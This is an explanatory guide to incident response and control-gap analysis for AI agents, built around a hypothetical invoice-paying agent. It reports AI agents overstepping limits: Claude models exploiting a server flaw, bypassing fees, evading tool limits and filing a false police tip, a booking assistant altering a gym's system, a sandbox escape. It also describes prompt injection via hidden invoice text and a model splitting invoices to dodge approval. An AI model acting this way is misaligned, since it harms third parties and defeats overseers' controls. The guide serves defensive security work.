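After a bad payment, the manufacturer needs to act within minutes, because the agent may still be paying invoices and money gets harder to recover once it has left the account. Finding the fault can take weeks and is less urgent. OpenAI divides the response into four stages: stop the work, contain the problem, recover what the agent changed, and learn from the cause.

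### What counts as an incident, and how serious it is

OpenAI defines an agent incident as a failure or misuse that creates an unauthorised effect, or plausibly could. This includes accidents, such as when the invoice agent mistakes a reminder for a new invoice and pays twice. It also includes attacks that cause no loss, such as when hidden text in a PDF makes the agent request a payment to a stranger but the payment system rejects it.

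Blocked attempts matter because the agent may next try a route that no rule covers. But the manufacturer can't investigate every block, since many are false alarms. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prioritising high-risk cases, including those where a guardrail stopped an action or a reviewer refused it. The manufacturer could open an incident whenever a blocked request would have moved money or data against its policy, and only log the rest, such as a request with no invoice number.

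OpenAI bases severity on the completed effect and the effective blast radius. Responders ask what has changed, what is still active and whether other deployments are exposed. OpenAI gives no scale, but the manufacturer might grade four events like this:

| Event | Completed effect | Harm still possible | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment system rejects a payment to a stranger's account | None | Little by this route, though other invoices may contain the same hidden text | Low |
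| The agent has paid $15,000 in duplicates and is still running | $15,000 has left the company | More duplicates, until the $50,000 hold | High |
| The same, after someone has stopped the agent | $15,000 has left the company | None from this agent | Medium |
| The agent has emailed a supplier's bank details to a stranger | A disclosure that nobody can reverse | Fraud against the supplier | High |

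Stopping the agent lowers the severity of the duplicate payments, even though it recovers none of the money. Severity can also rise without any new loss, for example if the manufacturer learns that three subsidiaries run the same agent with the same fault.

### Six duplicate payments

Suppose several suppliers use the same billing service. One Monday, after an update, the service resends old invoices and drops the hyphen from their numbers, so that F-2207 arrives as F2207. The payment system looks for duplicates by comparing suppliers and invoice numbers, so it treats F2207 as new. The amounts match the purchase orders, so the agent pays four of these invoices on Monday, $15,000 in all, and the money leaves in the evening batch. On Tuesday morning the agent adds two more, worth $5,500 in all, to the next batch. At 10 a.m. a supplier's bookkeeper phones to ask why the manufacturer has paid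 twice.

1. **Stop.** The clerk who takes the call ends the running task, pauses the schedule that starts new ones and holds the evening batch. The clerk has the authority to do this without first proving that the agent is at fault, because a mistaken stop costs only a short delay.
2. **Contain.** The response team switches off the payment tool but lets the agent go on reading invoices and matching them to orders, so that clerks can make the payments. OpenAI advises removing the narrowest risky capability for this reason. The team also saves the harness records and the agent's memory before anyone restarts anything, then searches the log for invoice numbers that match once the punctuation is gone. It finds all six payments.
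3. **Recover.** A clerk cancels the two payments still in the batch and asks the suppliers to return the other four.
4. **Learn.** The manufacturer works out why its rules and reviews let the duplicates through, changes them and tests the changes.

### Stopping the task and revoking its authority

Ending a task stops the agent's work, while revoking its authority makes other systems refuse its requests. Neither does the job of the other, as the state of the invoice agent on Tuesday at 10 a.m. shows:

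| What is active | If the clerk only ends the task | If the clerk only revokes the authority |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's run | It stops | It continues, but its requests start to fail |
| The task token | It stays valid for up to two hours | The credential broker refuses it at once |
| A payment credential issued a minute ago | It works for another minute | It may still work for another minute |
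| Two payments in the evening batch | They go out | They go out |
| The delivery agent, working on a question from the invoice agent | It may continue | It continues until its own credentials fail |
| The next scheduled run | It starts as usual | It starts, but cannot get credentials |

The payment credential may still work after it is revoked, depending on how systems check tokens. Some check with the issuer each time and can refuse a revoked token immediately. Others check only the signature and expiry time, so they accept the token until it expires. This delay hardly matters if the credential lasts two minutes. If an old accounting program accepts a fixed key that never expires, the team has to replace the key.

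The order of the steps also matters. OpenAI recommends that a suspension stop the issue of new credentials, end the affected tasks and sessions, and pass the revocation on to other systems. If the clerk ended the task but the broker kept issuing credentials, the scheduler could start another run with new ones. Responders should then verify that access issued earlier and work delegated to others have ended.

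Delegated work is easy to miss because a sub-agent may run as a separate program with its own credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators cannot always see when an agent creates sub-agents or extends a chain of delegation. The parent call numbers in the log help the manufacturer find these sub-agents. If the delivery agent belongs to a logistics company, the manufacturer can cut the agent off from the manufacturer's systems but has to ask the logistics company to stop it.

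A sudden stop can do damage. If the agent stops after submitting a payment but before marking the invoice as paid, the next run may pay it again. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by having routine stops take effect between invoices and reserving immediate stops for cases where waiting would do more harm.

### Which steps software can take alone

An agent can make many payments before a person can respond, so some containment has to be automatic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

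OpenAI would automate only well-bounded steps that a company has approved in advance, and leave material or ambiguous incidents to people. For the invoice agent, the company could automate steps that delay work but not steps that change records. Software could hold the evening batch, refuse new payment credentials or block an email address, since a clerk can undo any of these within minutes. A person should decide whether to reverse a payment that has gone out, edit a supplier's record or accuse a supplier of fraud, because doing so on a false alarm would harm somebody.

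Attackers can also exploit automatic containment. Someone who knows that five suspicious invoices shut down all payments could send five at the end of every month. This would be less useful to the attacker if the system suspended payments only to the affected supplier and alerted a person before going further.

### Why a stop should not need the model's consent

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026).

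Microsoft has also drafted rules for how its models should behave. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published in September 2026, and plans a revised version to guide development from 2027.

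A model that accepts shutdown is useful because it can finish the current record, report what it left undone and refrain from looking for a way to continue. But a stop that depends on the model's cooperation is likely to fail when the manufacturer most needs it. An agent following instructions hidden in an invoice may ignore a message telling it to stop, or falsely report that it has stopped. If the harness has frozen, the message won't reach the model at all.

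The manufacturer's stop button should therefore act on the systems around the model, so that it works whether or not the model processes or follows an instruction to stop. It can end the agent's process on the server, make the broker refuse the agent's requests and hold the payment batch, using an account that the agent cannot use.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic had to deal with several incidents of its own in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites and servers:

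- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form;
- getting around a token or a fee to reach data;
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool that fetches web pages.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

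Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that most of the cases came to light in a transcript review that began in July. Anthropic first examined cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access, then widened the search to other runs in which Claude could have gone online. It looked for severe incidents before minor ones. Rijo points out that Anthropic does not give the number of incidents or the number of transcripts it reviewed, so nobody outside the company can estimate how often Claude did these things.

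The best-documented case is a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which invited tips about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the form as a witness who recalled seeing someone matching the description nearby. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (102.5 The Bone, 2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

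The tip had little effect because the police website marked it as spam and no homicide investigator received it. But the police's own filter limited the harm, and they said this did not make the incident less serious, according to Landymore (2026) in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. Without the filter, detectives might have spent time on an invented witness.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Detection took 72 days and notification another nine, so notifying outsiders faster would have shortened the delay only slightly. Holding every form until someone had reviewed it could have prevented the tip.

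Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. This is much broader than removing only the narrowest risky capability, but it is reasonable while the review continues, because Anthropic cannot yet know which other evaluations have the same problem.

An earlier investigation shows that a company can search too narrowly. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The scan missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while preparing material for the evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider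 search that followed. A first pass through roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. All four occurred in tests built by one partner, where a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet although its instructions described a simulation.

### What can be undone

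Rollback means restoring an earlier state. The clerk who cancels two payments in the evening batch has rolled them back completely. Rolling back a whole database is riskier. If the agent had damaged some supplier records on Monday, restoring Sunday's backup would also erase every correct change employees had made since. It is safer to use the log to find the agent's changes and reverse only those.

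A company may need to roll back the agent itself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions so that the company can return to one that behaved well. These versions should include the agent's memory. If the invoice agent saved a note on Monday that these suppliers now write their invoice numbers without hyphens, it could treat the next resent invoice as new even after the manufacturer has repaired everything else.

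A compensating action makes up for an effect that the company cannot reverse directly. The $15,000 has left the manufacturer's account, but the suppliers can send it back or deduct it from their next invoices. Compensation depends on other people, so if the supplier that received $2,700 has since gone bankrupt, the manufacturer may recover only $12,300.

| Effect | Repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
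| Two payments in the batch, $5,500 | Cancel them | Nothing |
| Four payments sent, $15,000 | Ask for refunds or credits | Money that a supplier cannot repay |
| An email promising early payment | Send a correction | A supplier who has already relied on the promise |
| Bank details sent to a stranger | Warn the supplier and watch for fraud | The stranger's copy |

An agent may also be unable to undo an action that someone else could reverse. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system, without approval, so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved, and could not reverse the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treats the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its goal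 in a way that conflicts with the user's intention.

The gym's staff might have been able to put the customer back on the list, but only if somebody told them in time. Once the class had taken place, nobody could restore the customer's chance of a spot. Before an agent acts, a company therefore needs to know which effects it can reverse itself, which it needs somebody else's help to reverse, and how long that help will be available. The manufacturer, for example, can cancel a payment only until the evening, so an alert that nobody reads until the next morning comes too late to simply cancel it.

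### Finding the cause in the whole system

The simplest explanation for the duplicate payments is a missing hyphen. But if the manufacturer only made its payment system ignore hyphens, it would pay twice again the next time a supplier added "COPY" to an invoice number.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend investigating incidents with Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), because security failures often arise from how components interact. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the method to analyse accidents in complex systems. Investigators first gather the facts and map who or what was supposed to control what. For each person or component, they ask what it should have done, what it did and why that seemed reasonable at the time. They then look for flaws that affect the whole system, such as poor communication, and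 recommend changes.

| Part of the system | Its job | What happened | Why it seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing service | Number invoices consistently | It changed the format without notice | No contract required notice |
| Payment system | Reject duplicates | It compared the numbers character by character | Each supplier had always used one format |
| Order system | Show what the company still owes | It listed paid orders as open | Orders closed only at the end of the month |
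| Invoice agent | Match each invoice to an order | It found an open order at the right price | Nothing in its tools showed the earlier payment |
| Clerks | Approve large payments | They saw none of the duplicates | Every one was below $10,000 |
| Finance manager | Set the rules | Nobody limited the total paid on each order | The trial period had produced no duplicates |

The most useful correction is a limit on the total paid against each order, which would have stopped all six duplicates whatever their invoice numbers. Closing orders as soon as the company pays them would also help. Replacing the model would probably have changed little, because the agent had no sign that the orders were already paid.

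A full CAST analysis takes many hours of interviews and checking, so it isn't practical for every blocked request. The manufacturer could reserve it for incidents that caused a loss and near misses that several controls failed to catch.

### Drills and the decision to restart

A response plan can fail for ordinary reasons, such as an expired password or a phone number that belongs to a former employee. OpenAI recommends practising the plan before an agent gets broad autonomy, and suggests two scenarios, a compromised capability and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. For the first, the manufacturer could replace the purchase-order tool in a test environment with a copy that returns false prices. For the second, it could hide a request for a made-up supplier's bank details in a test invoice.

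The drill should measure the time from the first alert until the last credential stops working, and check whether the delivery agent stops too. It should also test whether the team can list every affected payment from the log. At least one drill should take place at night without warning, because invoices arrive then too.

OpenAI also advises writing down in advance what it takes to resume operation. After an incident, employees want the agent back and the backlog grows, so conditions written that week are likely to be lenient. The manufacturer could require that:

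- the team has identified the cause, and the new rules reject all six duplicates in a test;
- every run, credential and sub-agent from before the stop has ended;
- the agent's memory contains nothing it saved during the incident;
- the finance manager, who did not build the correction, approves the restart;
- for the first two weeks, an employee approves every payment above $2,000.

The last condition follows advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to reduce an agent's autonomy after a failure and expand it again as evaluations allow. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic set restart conditions for people as well as software. It paused some training and reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous roles, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

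A test on known cases is a weak condition by itself. Anthropic says its new tools blocked every case in its October report, as Rijo notes, but its engineers knew about those cases. The manufacturer should test its new rules on duplicate invoices that the people who wrote the rules have not seen, such as one split in two or resent under a parent company's name.

### Duties to report incidents

Laws that specifically require companies to report AI incidents mainly cover developers of the most capable models and providers of high-risk systems. Data-protection law applies much more widely.

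| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | At most 15 days after learning of a serious incident; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, with the other high-risk rules |
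| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations that decide how personal data is used | 72 hours after learning of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 25 May 2018 |

Article 26 of the AI Act also requires a company that uses a high-risk system to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities, when it identifies a serious incident. The invoice agent is probably not a high-risk system, so the duplicate payments would trigger none of these duties. Sending a sole trader's bank details to a stranger would probably require a report under data-protection law if the manufacturer operates in the EU.

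Many incidents that matter to the people affected fall outside these laws. California's definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it probably excludes a false tip that ended up in a police spam folder. The manufacturer can fill part of this gap by contract. If it buys its agent from a provider, it can require the provider to report any unauthorised action in the manufacturer's systems within, say, two days. It can promise its suppliers the same notice.

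## How does a company find the gaps in its existing controls?

The manufacturer learned from the duplicate payments that nothing limited the total paid on each order, but by then $15,000 had left its account. A company can find many such gaps before an incident by listing what its agent can do, asking how each action could go wrong and checking which controls would work. A control gap is a combination of a capability and a risk for which no working control exists.

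### The capability profile

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, the risk framework from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), uses "capability" to mean the actions that a system can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has. For example, the invoice agent can submit payments because it has a credential and a payment tool. People who compare AI models use the same word for skill, such as how well a model plans or writes code. In that sense, the invoice agent is capable of working out why an invoice and an order disagree because its model is good at such problems.

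A capability profile lists the kinds of action that one deployment can carry out on its own. The invoice agent's could look like this:

| Capability | What the agent can complete on its own | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Read supplier emails and invoices | Reading everything in the billing mailbox | It has no access to other mailboxes |
| Look up orders and supplier records | Lookups for the current invoice | Its credential covers no other order or supplier |
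| Pay suppliers | Payments up to $10,000 per invoice and $50,000 between reviews | The payment system holds anything larger |
| Email people outside the company | Most messages, to any address | After it reads bank details, the gateway lets it email only that supplier and staff until the run ends |
| Question the delivery agent | Any question about a delivery | The delivery agent can read only one note per question |
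| Save notes for later runs | Any text | Nothing |

The last column matters because the same tool can give two agents different profiles. GovTech counts official communication as a capability only if the agent can send messages without human oversight. If a clerk had to approve every email, the fourth row would show that the agent can draft emails but not send them.

GovTech lists capabilities instead of tools because several search tools may do the same job, and one tool can allow many different actions. If the manufacturer switches to another email program, the profile stays the same.

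The framework suggests having developers declare an agent's capabilities on a simple form and a central team check it. The form shows only what the developers think they built, so the team should compare it with the permissions in the agent's credentials. For example, a credential might still include a permission from testing that lets the agent edit orders. The log won't show that permission if the agent has never used it. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* adds that a system has a capability if any one of its agents has it, so the delivery agent's actions belong in the profile too.

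### How a new model can open a gap

Suppose the manufacturer gives the agent a stronger model and changes nothing else. A supplier sends a $24,000 invoice, which a clerk must approve because it is over the $10,000 threshold, and the clerks are busy. The old model always waited. The new one emails the supplier to ask for three $8,000 invoices instead, and pays them without approval. It has used only its email and payment tools. The threshold had always applied to single invoices rather than whole orders, but this did no harm until a model could plan around it.

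A new model can also change which inputs can influence the agent. If the old model processed only text and the new one also processes images, an instruction hidden in a photograph of a delivery note can mislead the agent. A filter that scans only text would miss it.

Real models have changed in the same kind of way. For example, a recent model escaped the AI Security Institute's sandbox unnoticed far more often than earlier models had.

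OpenAI's checklist calls for a new review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or an execution environment that could change its impact. A new model should also trigger a review, although the checklist doesn't include it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list model changes among the conditions to evaluate. They also recommend regularly testing whether an agent can get past its guardrails, its monitors and the people who approve its actions. The manufacturer could run such a test by giving the new model an invoice above the threshold, leaving the approval request unanswered and seeing what the agent tries.

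### GovTech's framework, step by step

GovTech calls its method the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework. IMDA's national framework refers companies to it for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*. The method goes from what an agent can do to what could go wrong, and from there to controls:

1. The company lists the system's capabilities. GovTech names 13, in three groups: cognitive (such as planning), interaction (such as sending official messages or making business transactions) and operational (such as running code). The company also examines the system's components, such as its model and memory, and its design, such as how its agents connect. These bring some risks to every agent, whatever it can do.
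2. For each of these elements, it considers three failure modes. The agent may perform badly, an attacker may manipulate it, or a tool or resource may malfunction.
3. It identifies the hazard, meaning the harm that would follow. There are nine categories, including breaches of data and the spread of false information.
4. It enters each plausible combination in a risk register. For the invoice agent, one entry could be that hidden text makes it pay a stranger. The element is business transactions, the failure mode is manipulation and the hazard is fraud. GovTech suggests keeping only risks that research or real cases support.
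5. It scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and keeps the risks that reach its thresholds.
6. It selects controls for the risks it kept. Every company must adopt the controls at Level 0, should adopt or adapt those at Level 1, and should consider those at Level 2 for high-risk systems. One suggestion for transactions is to let the agent only propose them and have a separate program carry them out.
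7. It judges the residual risk and adds controls if too much remains.

Companies have to adapt the controls to their own circumstances. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* gives two versions of the rule that a person must approve high-impact actions. One company requires a manager to approve transactions above $1,000 and a director to approve those above $10,000. A financial firm requires two approvals for every transaction. GovTech expects adapting the framework to take a company six to twelve months, including trials on two or three different systems.

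### Two worked examples

GovTech applies the method to two hypothetical agents. The first searches the web and writes research reports. The second lets people without technical training build simple web applications, which it deploys to a test environment.

| | Research agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 3 | 7 |
| Applicable risks | 38 | 48 |
| Minimum impact to count as relevant | 3 | 3 |
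| Minimum likelihood to count as relevant | 4 | 3 |
| Relevant risks | 10 | 25 |

For the research agent, prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, which makes it one of ten relevant risks. Those ten risks lead to 17 controls. For the coding agent, deleting database tables scores 3 for impact because the application never leaves the test environment. It scores 4 for likelihood because Replit's agent has done it.

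GovTech says the coding agent has more relevant risks both because it can do more and because its hypothetical owner is more cautious and so sets a lower threshold for relevance. GovTech doesn't publish the coding agent's scores, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the lower threshold.

The totals are also hard to reproduce. The published register contains 46 risks, fewer than the 48 that supposedly apply to the coding agent. The published scores for the research agent have 28 entries, and nine of them reach the threshold. The examples are therefore more useful as illustrations of the method than as measurements.

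### What the threshold changes

The 28 published entries are enough to test other thresholds. *For Governance Teams* proposes several for organisations with different attitudes to risk, and the last row below adds a stricter one.

| Rule for keeping a risk | Suggested for | Risks kept |
|---|---|---|
| Impact at least 3 and likelihood at least 2 | A conservative financial institution | 11 |
| Impact at least 3 and likelihood at least 4 | The research agent | 9 |
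| Impact at least 3 and likelihood at least 3, or impact at least 4 | Conservative organisations, such as hospitals | 9 |
| Impact at least 3 and likelihood at least 3 | Moderate organisations, such as online shops | 9 |
| Impact at least 4 and likelihood at least 3, or impact 5 | Aggressive organisations, such as start-ups | 8 |
| Impact at least 4 and likelihood 5 | None | 4 |

The number of risks needing controls ranges from four to 11 for the same agent. But GovTech's conservative, moderate and aggressive rules give almost the same result, because most risks score either high on both scales or low on at least one. For this agent, the judgement behind each score matters more than which of the three rules is used.

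*For AI Developers* uses a different rule for a real system, GovTech's own fact-checking agent. It multiplies each risk's impact by its likelihood and keeps those that score above 9, which leaves six of the 35 risks. A minimum score of 6 would keep 11. No risk scores between 7 and 15, so small changes to the threshold would not change which risks are kept.

Multiplying impact by likelihood can screen out risks that are severe but rare. Suppose the manufacturer rates the loss of its whole supplier database 4 for impact and 2 for likelihood. The product is 8, so the manufacturer drops the risk, yet it keeps a minor filing error that happens constantly and scores 2 × 5 = 10. GovTech's rule for conservative organisations avoids this by keeping every risk with an impact of at least 4, however unlikely.

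A low score can also depend on a control that the company already has. In the research agent's scores, poisoned memory has an impact of 3 but a likelihood of only 1, partly because only an authorised owner can update the memory. The risk then falls below the threshold, so the framework requires no control for it. Someone who later opens the memory to other users may not realise that the low score depended on that restriction. The manufacturer should score each risk first without its controls, or write down which control a low score relies on.

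Scoring a risk by the money lost in one incident can also understate it. GovTech's impact scale gives a loss below $10,000 a score of 2, $10,000 to $100,000 a 3, and $100,000 to $1 million a 4. The invoice agent's $900 subscription renewal would score 2, and the manufacturer would discard it under every rule in the table. The manufacturer should instead score the broader risk that the agent signs contracts nobody authorised, since the next one could run for three years. GovTech tells companies to adjust the scales to their own circumstances.

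### The gap table

A register can show which controls the manufacturer needs, but not whether they work. To check that, the manufacturer can record the state of its controls in each of the five categories for each of the six capabilities in its profile. In the table below, "tested" means that the control is enforced and someone has tried to get past it. "Untested" means that the control exists but nobody has tried to get past it.

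| Capability | Access restriction | Action limitation | Audit log | Human escalation | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read supplier emails and invoices | Tested | Not needed | Tested | Not needed | Untested |
| Look up orders and supplier records | Tested | Untested | Tested | Not needed | Tested |
| Pay suppliers | Tested | Tested | Tested | Untested | Tested |
| Email people outside the company | Absent | Tested | Tested | Untested | Untested |
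| Question the delivery agent | Tested | Untested | Absent | Not needed | Untested |
| Save notes for later runs | Untested | Absent | Absent | Not needed | Untested |

Payments score best because the manufacturer worried about money first. The approval step for payments is untested, since nobody has put a fake invoice into the clerks' queue. The drill for stopping the agent did not check whether the delivery agent stopped too, so that cell is also marked "untested".

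Each cell marked "tested" needs a record of what the test tried, the date, and the versions of the model and the tool. A test that the payment system rejects unknown accounts, for example, does not cover duplicate invoices. When the manufacturer changes the model, it should reset every cell whose test depended on how the agent behaved. It can keep the result for the payment system's $10,000 threshold, because the system will hold a payment of $10,001 whichever model requests it, but it should retest whether the agent can avoid the threshold.

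A company should also give a reason when it marks a control "not needed". The manufacturer decided that nobody has to approve lookups because the agent can retrieve only one supplier's record for each invoice. If someone later widens the agent's credential, that reason no longer holds.

### Combinations that the table misses

The table and GovTech's register both cover one capability at a time, and GovTech's framework treats risks from interactions between capabilities as residual. Testing every combination would take a long time, because six capabilities form 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, and the order of the actions can matter too.

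As a shorter method, OpenAI suggests tracing the path from text the company does not trust to an action with serious consequences, then finding the independent limit on that action. The manufacturer can do the same with confidential data and the ways it could leave the company. Four combinations stand out for the invoice agent.

| Combination | What could happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a supplier, then emailing | The agent sends bank details to a stranger | The gateway blocks the email |
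| Looking up a supplier, saving a note, then emailing the next day | The same, in a new run with an empty history | Nothing blocks the email |
| Emailing, then paying | The agent has a supplier split a large invoice into small ones | Nothing holds the payments |
| Questioning the delivery agent, then paying | The agent pays for goods after a wrong answer about the delivery | Nothing holds a payment below $10,000 |

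Three of the four combinations get past the controls. Two of those end in a payment, even though the gap table lists no absent controls in its payment row. The manufacturer can stop invoice splitting by applying the $10,000 threshold to the total billed on each order. The payment system could check deliveries by looking up the delivery record itself instead of relying on the agents.

### Three gaps and three decisions

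The gap table has four absent controls. Three decisions deal with all of them, each in a different way.

The delivery agent keeps its records apart from the main log. The manufacturer should add a control that sends these records to the main log with parent call numbers, because it is cheap and an investigator will need it. The IT manager is responsible for the change and has until the end of January. The team tests it by running a task with ten known actions and checking that the log contains all ten.

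Nothing limits or records the notes that the agent saves for later runs. The manufacturer could build a filter and a version history, but the notes aren't very useful. The most useful one says that one supplier bills freight separately, and an employee can put that in the supplier's record. So the manufacturer switches the notes off. This removes the need for two absent controls and two untested ones, and it closes the overnight route for bank details.

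The agent can email any address, so the manufacturer restricts it to addresses in the supplier records and holds all other messages for a clerk. The agent can then no longer email strangers without review, but it could still send one supplier's prices to another, and no fixed rule can recognise every confidential price in ordinary prose. GovTech's register suggests predefined templates for official messages, which would suit payment confirmations but not questions about a disputed invoice. The manufacturer accepts the remaining risk. The finance manager signs the decision, which lapses after six months unless someone renews it.

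GovTech recommends a "comply or explain" approach, in which a team either adopts a control or gives its reasons for not doing so. Its own fact-checking team recorded three residual risks and planned a response to each. It planned to monitor the system's calls and outputs for advanced prompt injection, collect user feedback to address false information that spreads from one step to the next, and run small trials with subject experts before wider use to address unreliable sources.

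### What existing security catalogues cover

Many companies already follow a catalogue of security controls and would rather extend it than start again. The best-known American one is SP 800-53, which NIST publishes for federal information systems. NIST also writes overlays, which select and adjust the relevant controls for particular kinds of system.

No such overlay exists yet for agents. NIST published a concept paper for AI overlays in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025), still listed the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposed when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. That update changed the project's name from "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems", after an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to use "Super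 Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of 243 controls for AI. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* estimates how well SP 800-53 covers each of them. The average estimated coverage is 74.4%, with coverage rated full for 37 controls, substantial for 161, partial for 43 and weak for two.

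This doesn't mean that a company that follows SP 800-53 is three-quarters of the way to securing its agents. The entry most relevant to agents is for a control called "Agents Security Boundaries", but its rating is based on measures for developing software and managing changes to machine-learning pipelines. The gaps listed there concern training infrastructure, with no mention of what an agent may access or do.

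Neighbouring entries have the same problem. The sandboxing entry discusses red teaming, and the source code management entry discusses monitoring models in operation. The explanations may have been written for a different list of controls. Even if every explanation were right, the average would weight cable security and agent boundaries equally.

Microsoft's *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance* compares the company's toolkit for governing agents with a widely used list of safeguards from the Center for Internet Security, but its figures are inconsistent. In the summary, the toolkit fully addresses 28 of 42 relevant safeguards. In the table below it, the toolkit fully addresses 35 of 52, though both counts round to 67%. Microsoft describes the mapping as a self-assessment and not a certification.

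One of the "full" ratings is for an incident response process, and the evidence is a document that describes a workflow. The mapping separately lists the lack of designated people to handle incidents as a gap. A company could get a full rating for its response process with nobody to carry it out. Microsoft reasonably says that appointing those people is the customer's job, but the percentage doesn't show whether the customer has done it.

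The manufacturer's gap table shows that coverage can be a poor measure of how well controls work. Of the 25 cells that need a control, 21 have one, so coverage is 84%, but only 12 (48%) have a control that has passed a test. Neither figure includes the combinations or reflects that a failed payment limit would cost more than a missing record of a lookup.

GovTech's framework does not solve this problem yet either. LatticeFlow AI's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, an online copy of the December 2025 version, has a place for tests that would establish whether each control passes or fails, but it contains no tests yet. GovTech acknowledges that nobody has evaluated the framework empirically.

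### Whether the old controls are enough

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want companies to handle AI security within their existing security frameworks. They argue that AI systems run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other software. But they warn that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. OpenAI likewise tells security leaders that the basic concepts should be familiar, but that many frameworks and protocols are still being extended to suit agents.

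In January 2026, NIST asked the public about this in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that worries about these threats hold back adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. One respondent, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, expects companies to adopt agents more readily once the deeper security problems are addressed.

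The responses are opinions from people who chose to reply, some of whom may sell security products or agents. Few of them consider the old controls sufficient as they are, but the responses don't measure how often those controls fail.

The invoice agent example partly supports both views. Companies used separate accounts, payment thresholds and protected logs long before they used agents, and these controls prevent the manufacturer's largest losses. But most of the gaps the manufacturer found involve things its older controls were not designed for, such as notes that influence later runs, permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one, and a change of model that makes an old rule easy to avoid. The older controls therefore "mostly suffice" to cap the loss from a bad payment, but not to stop text in an invoice from triggering an action.

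### When a gap cannot be closed

Some gaps will remain, such as the risk of paying for consulting hours that nobody worked. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They say that, until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

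A strict reading of this advice would rule out the current invoice agent, because it handles suppliers' bank details and can make payments the company may be unable to recover. The advice would probably allow a more limited version that matches invoices to orders and leaves every payment to a clerk.

Under OpenAI's approach to autonomy, a company starts an agent with a narrow purpose and can consider expanding its capabilities as the company gains evidence that the limits work. Before each expansion, security teams should know what new authority the agent would get, confirm that someone has approved it, and check that monitoring and recovery would still be adequate. They should also have written down how the agent could fail or be misused and which actions need approval.

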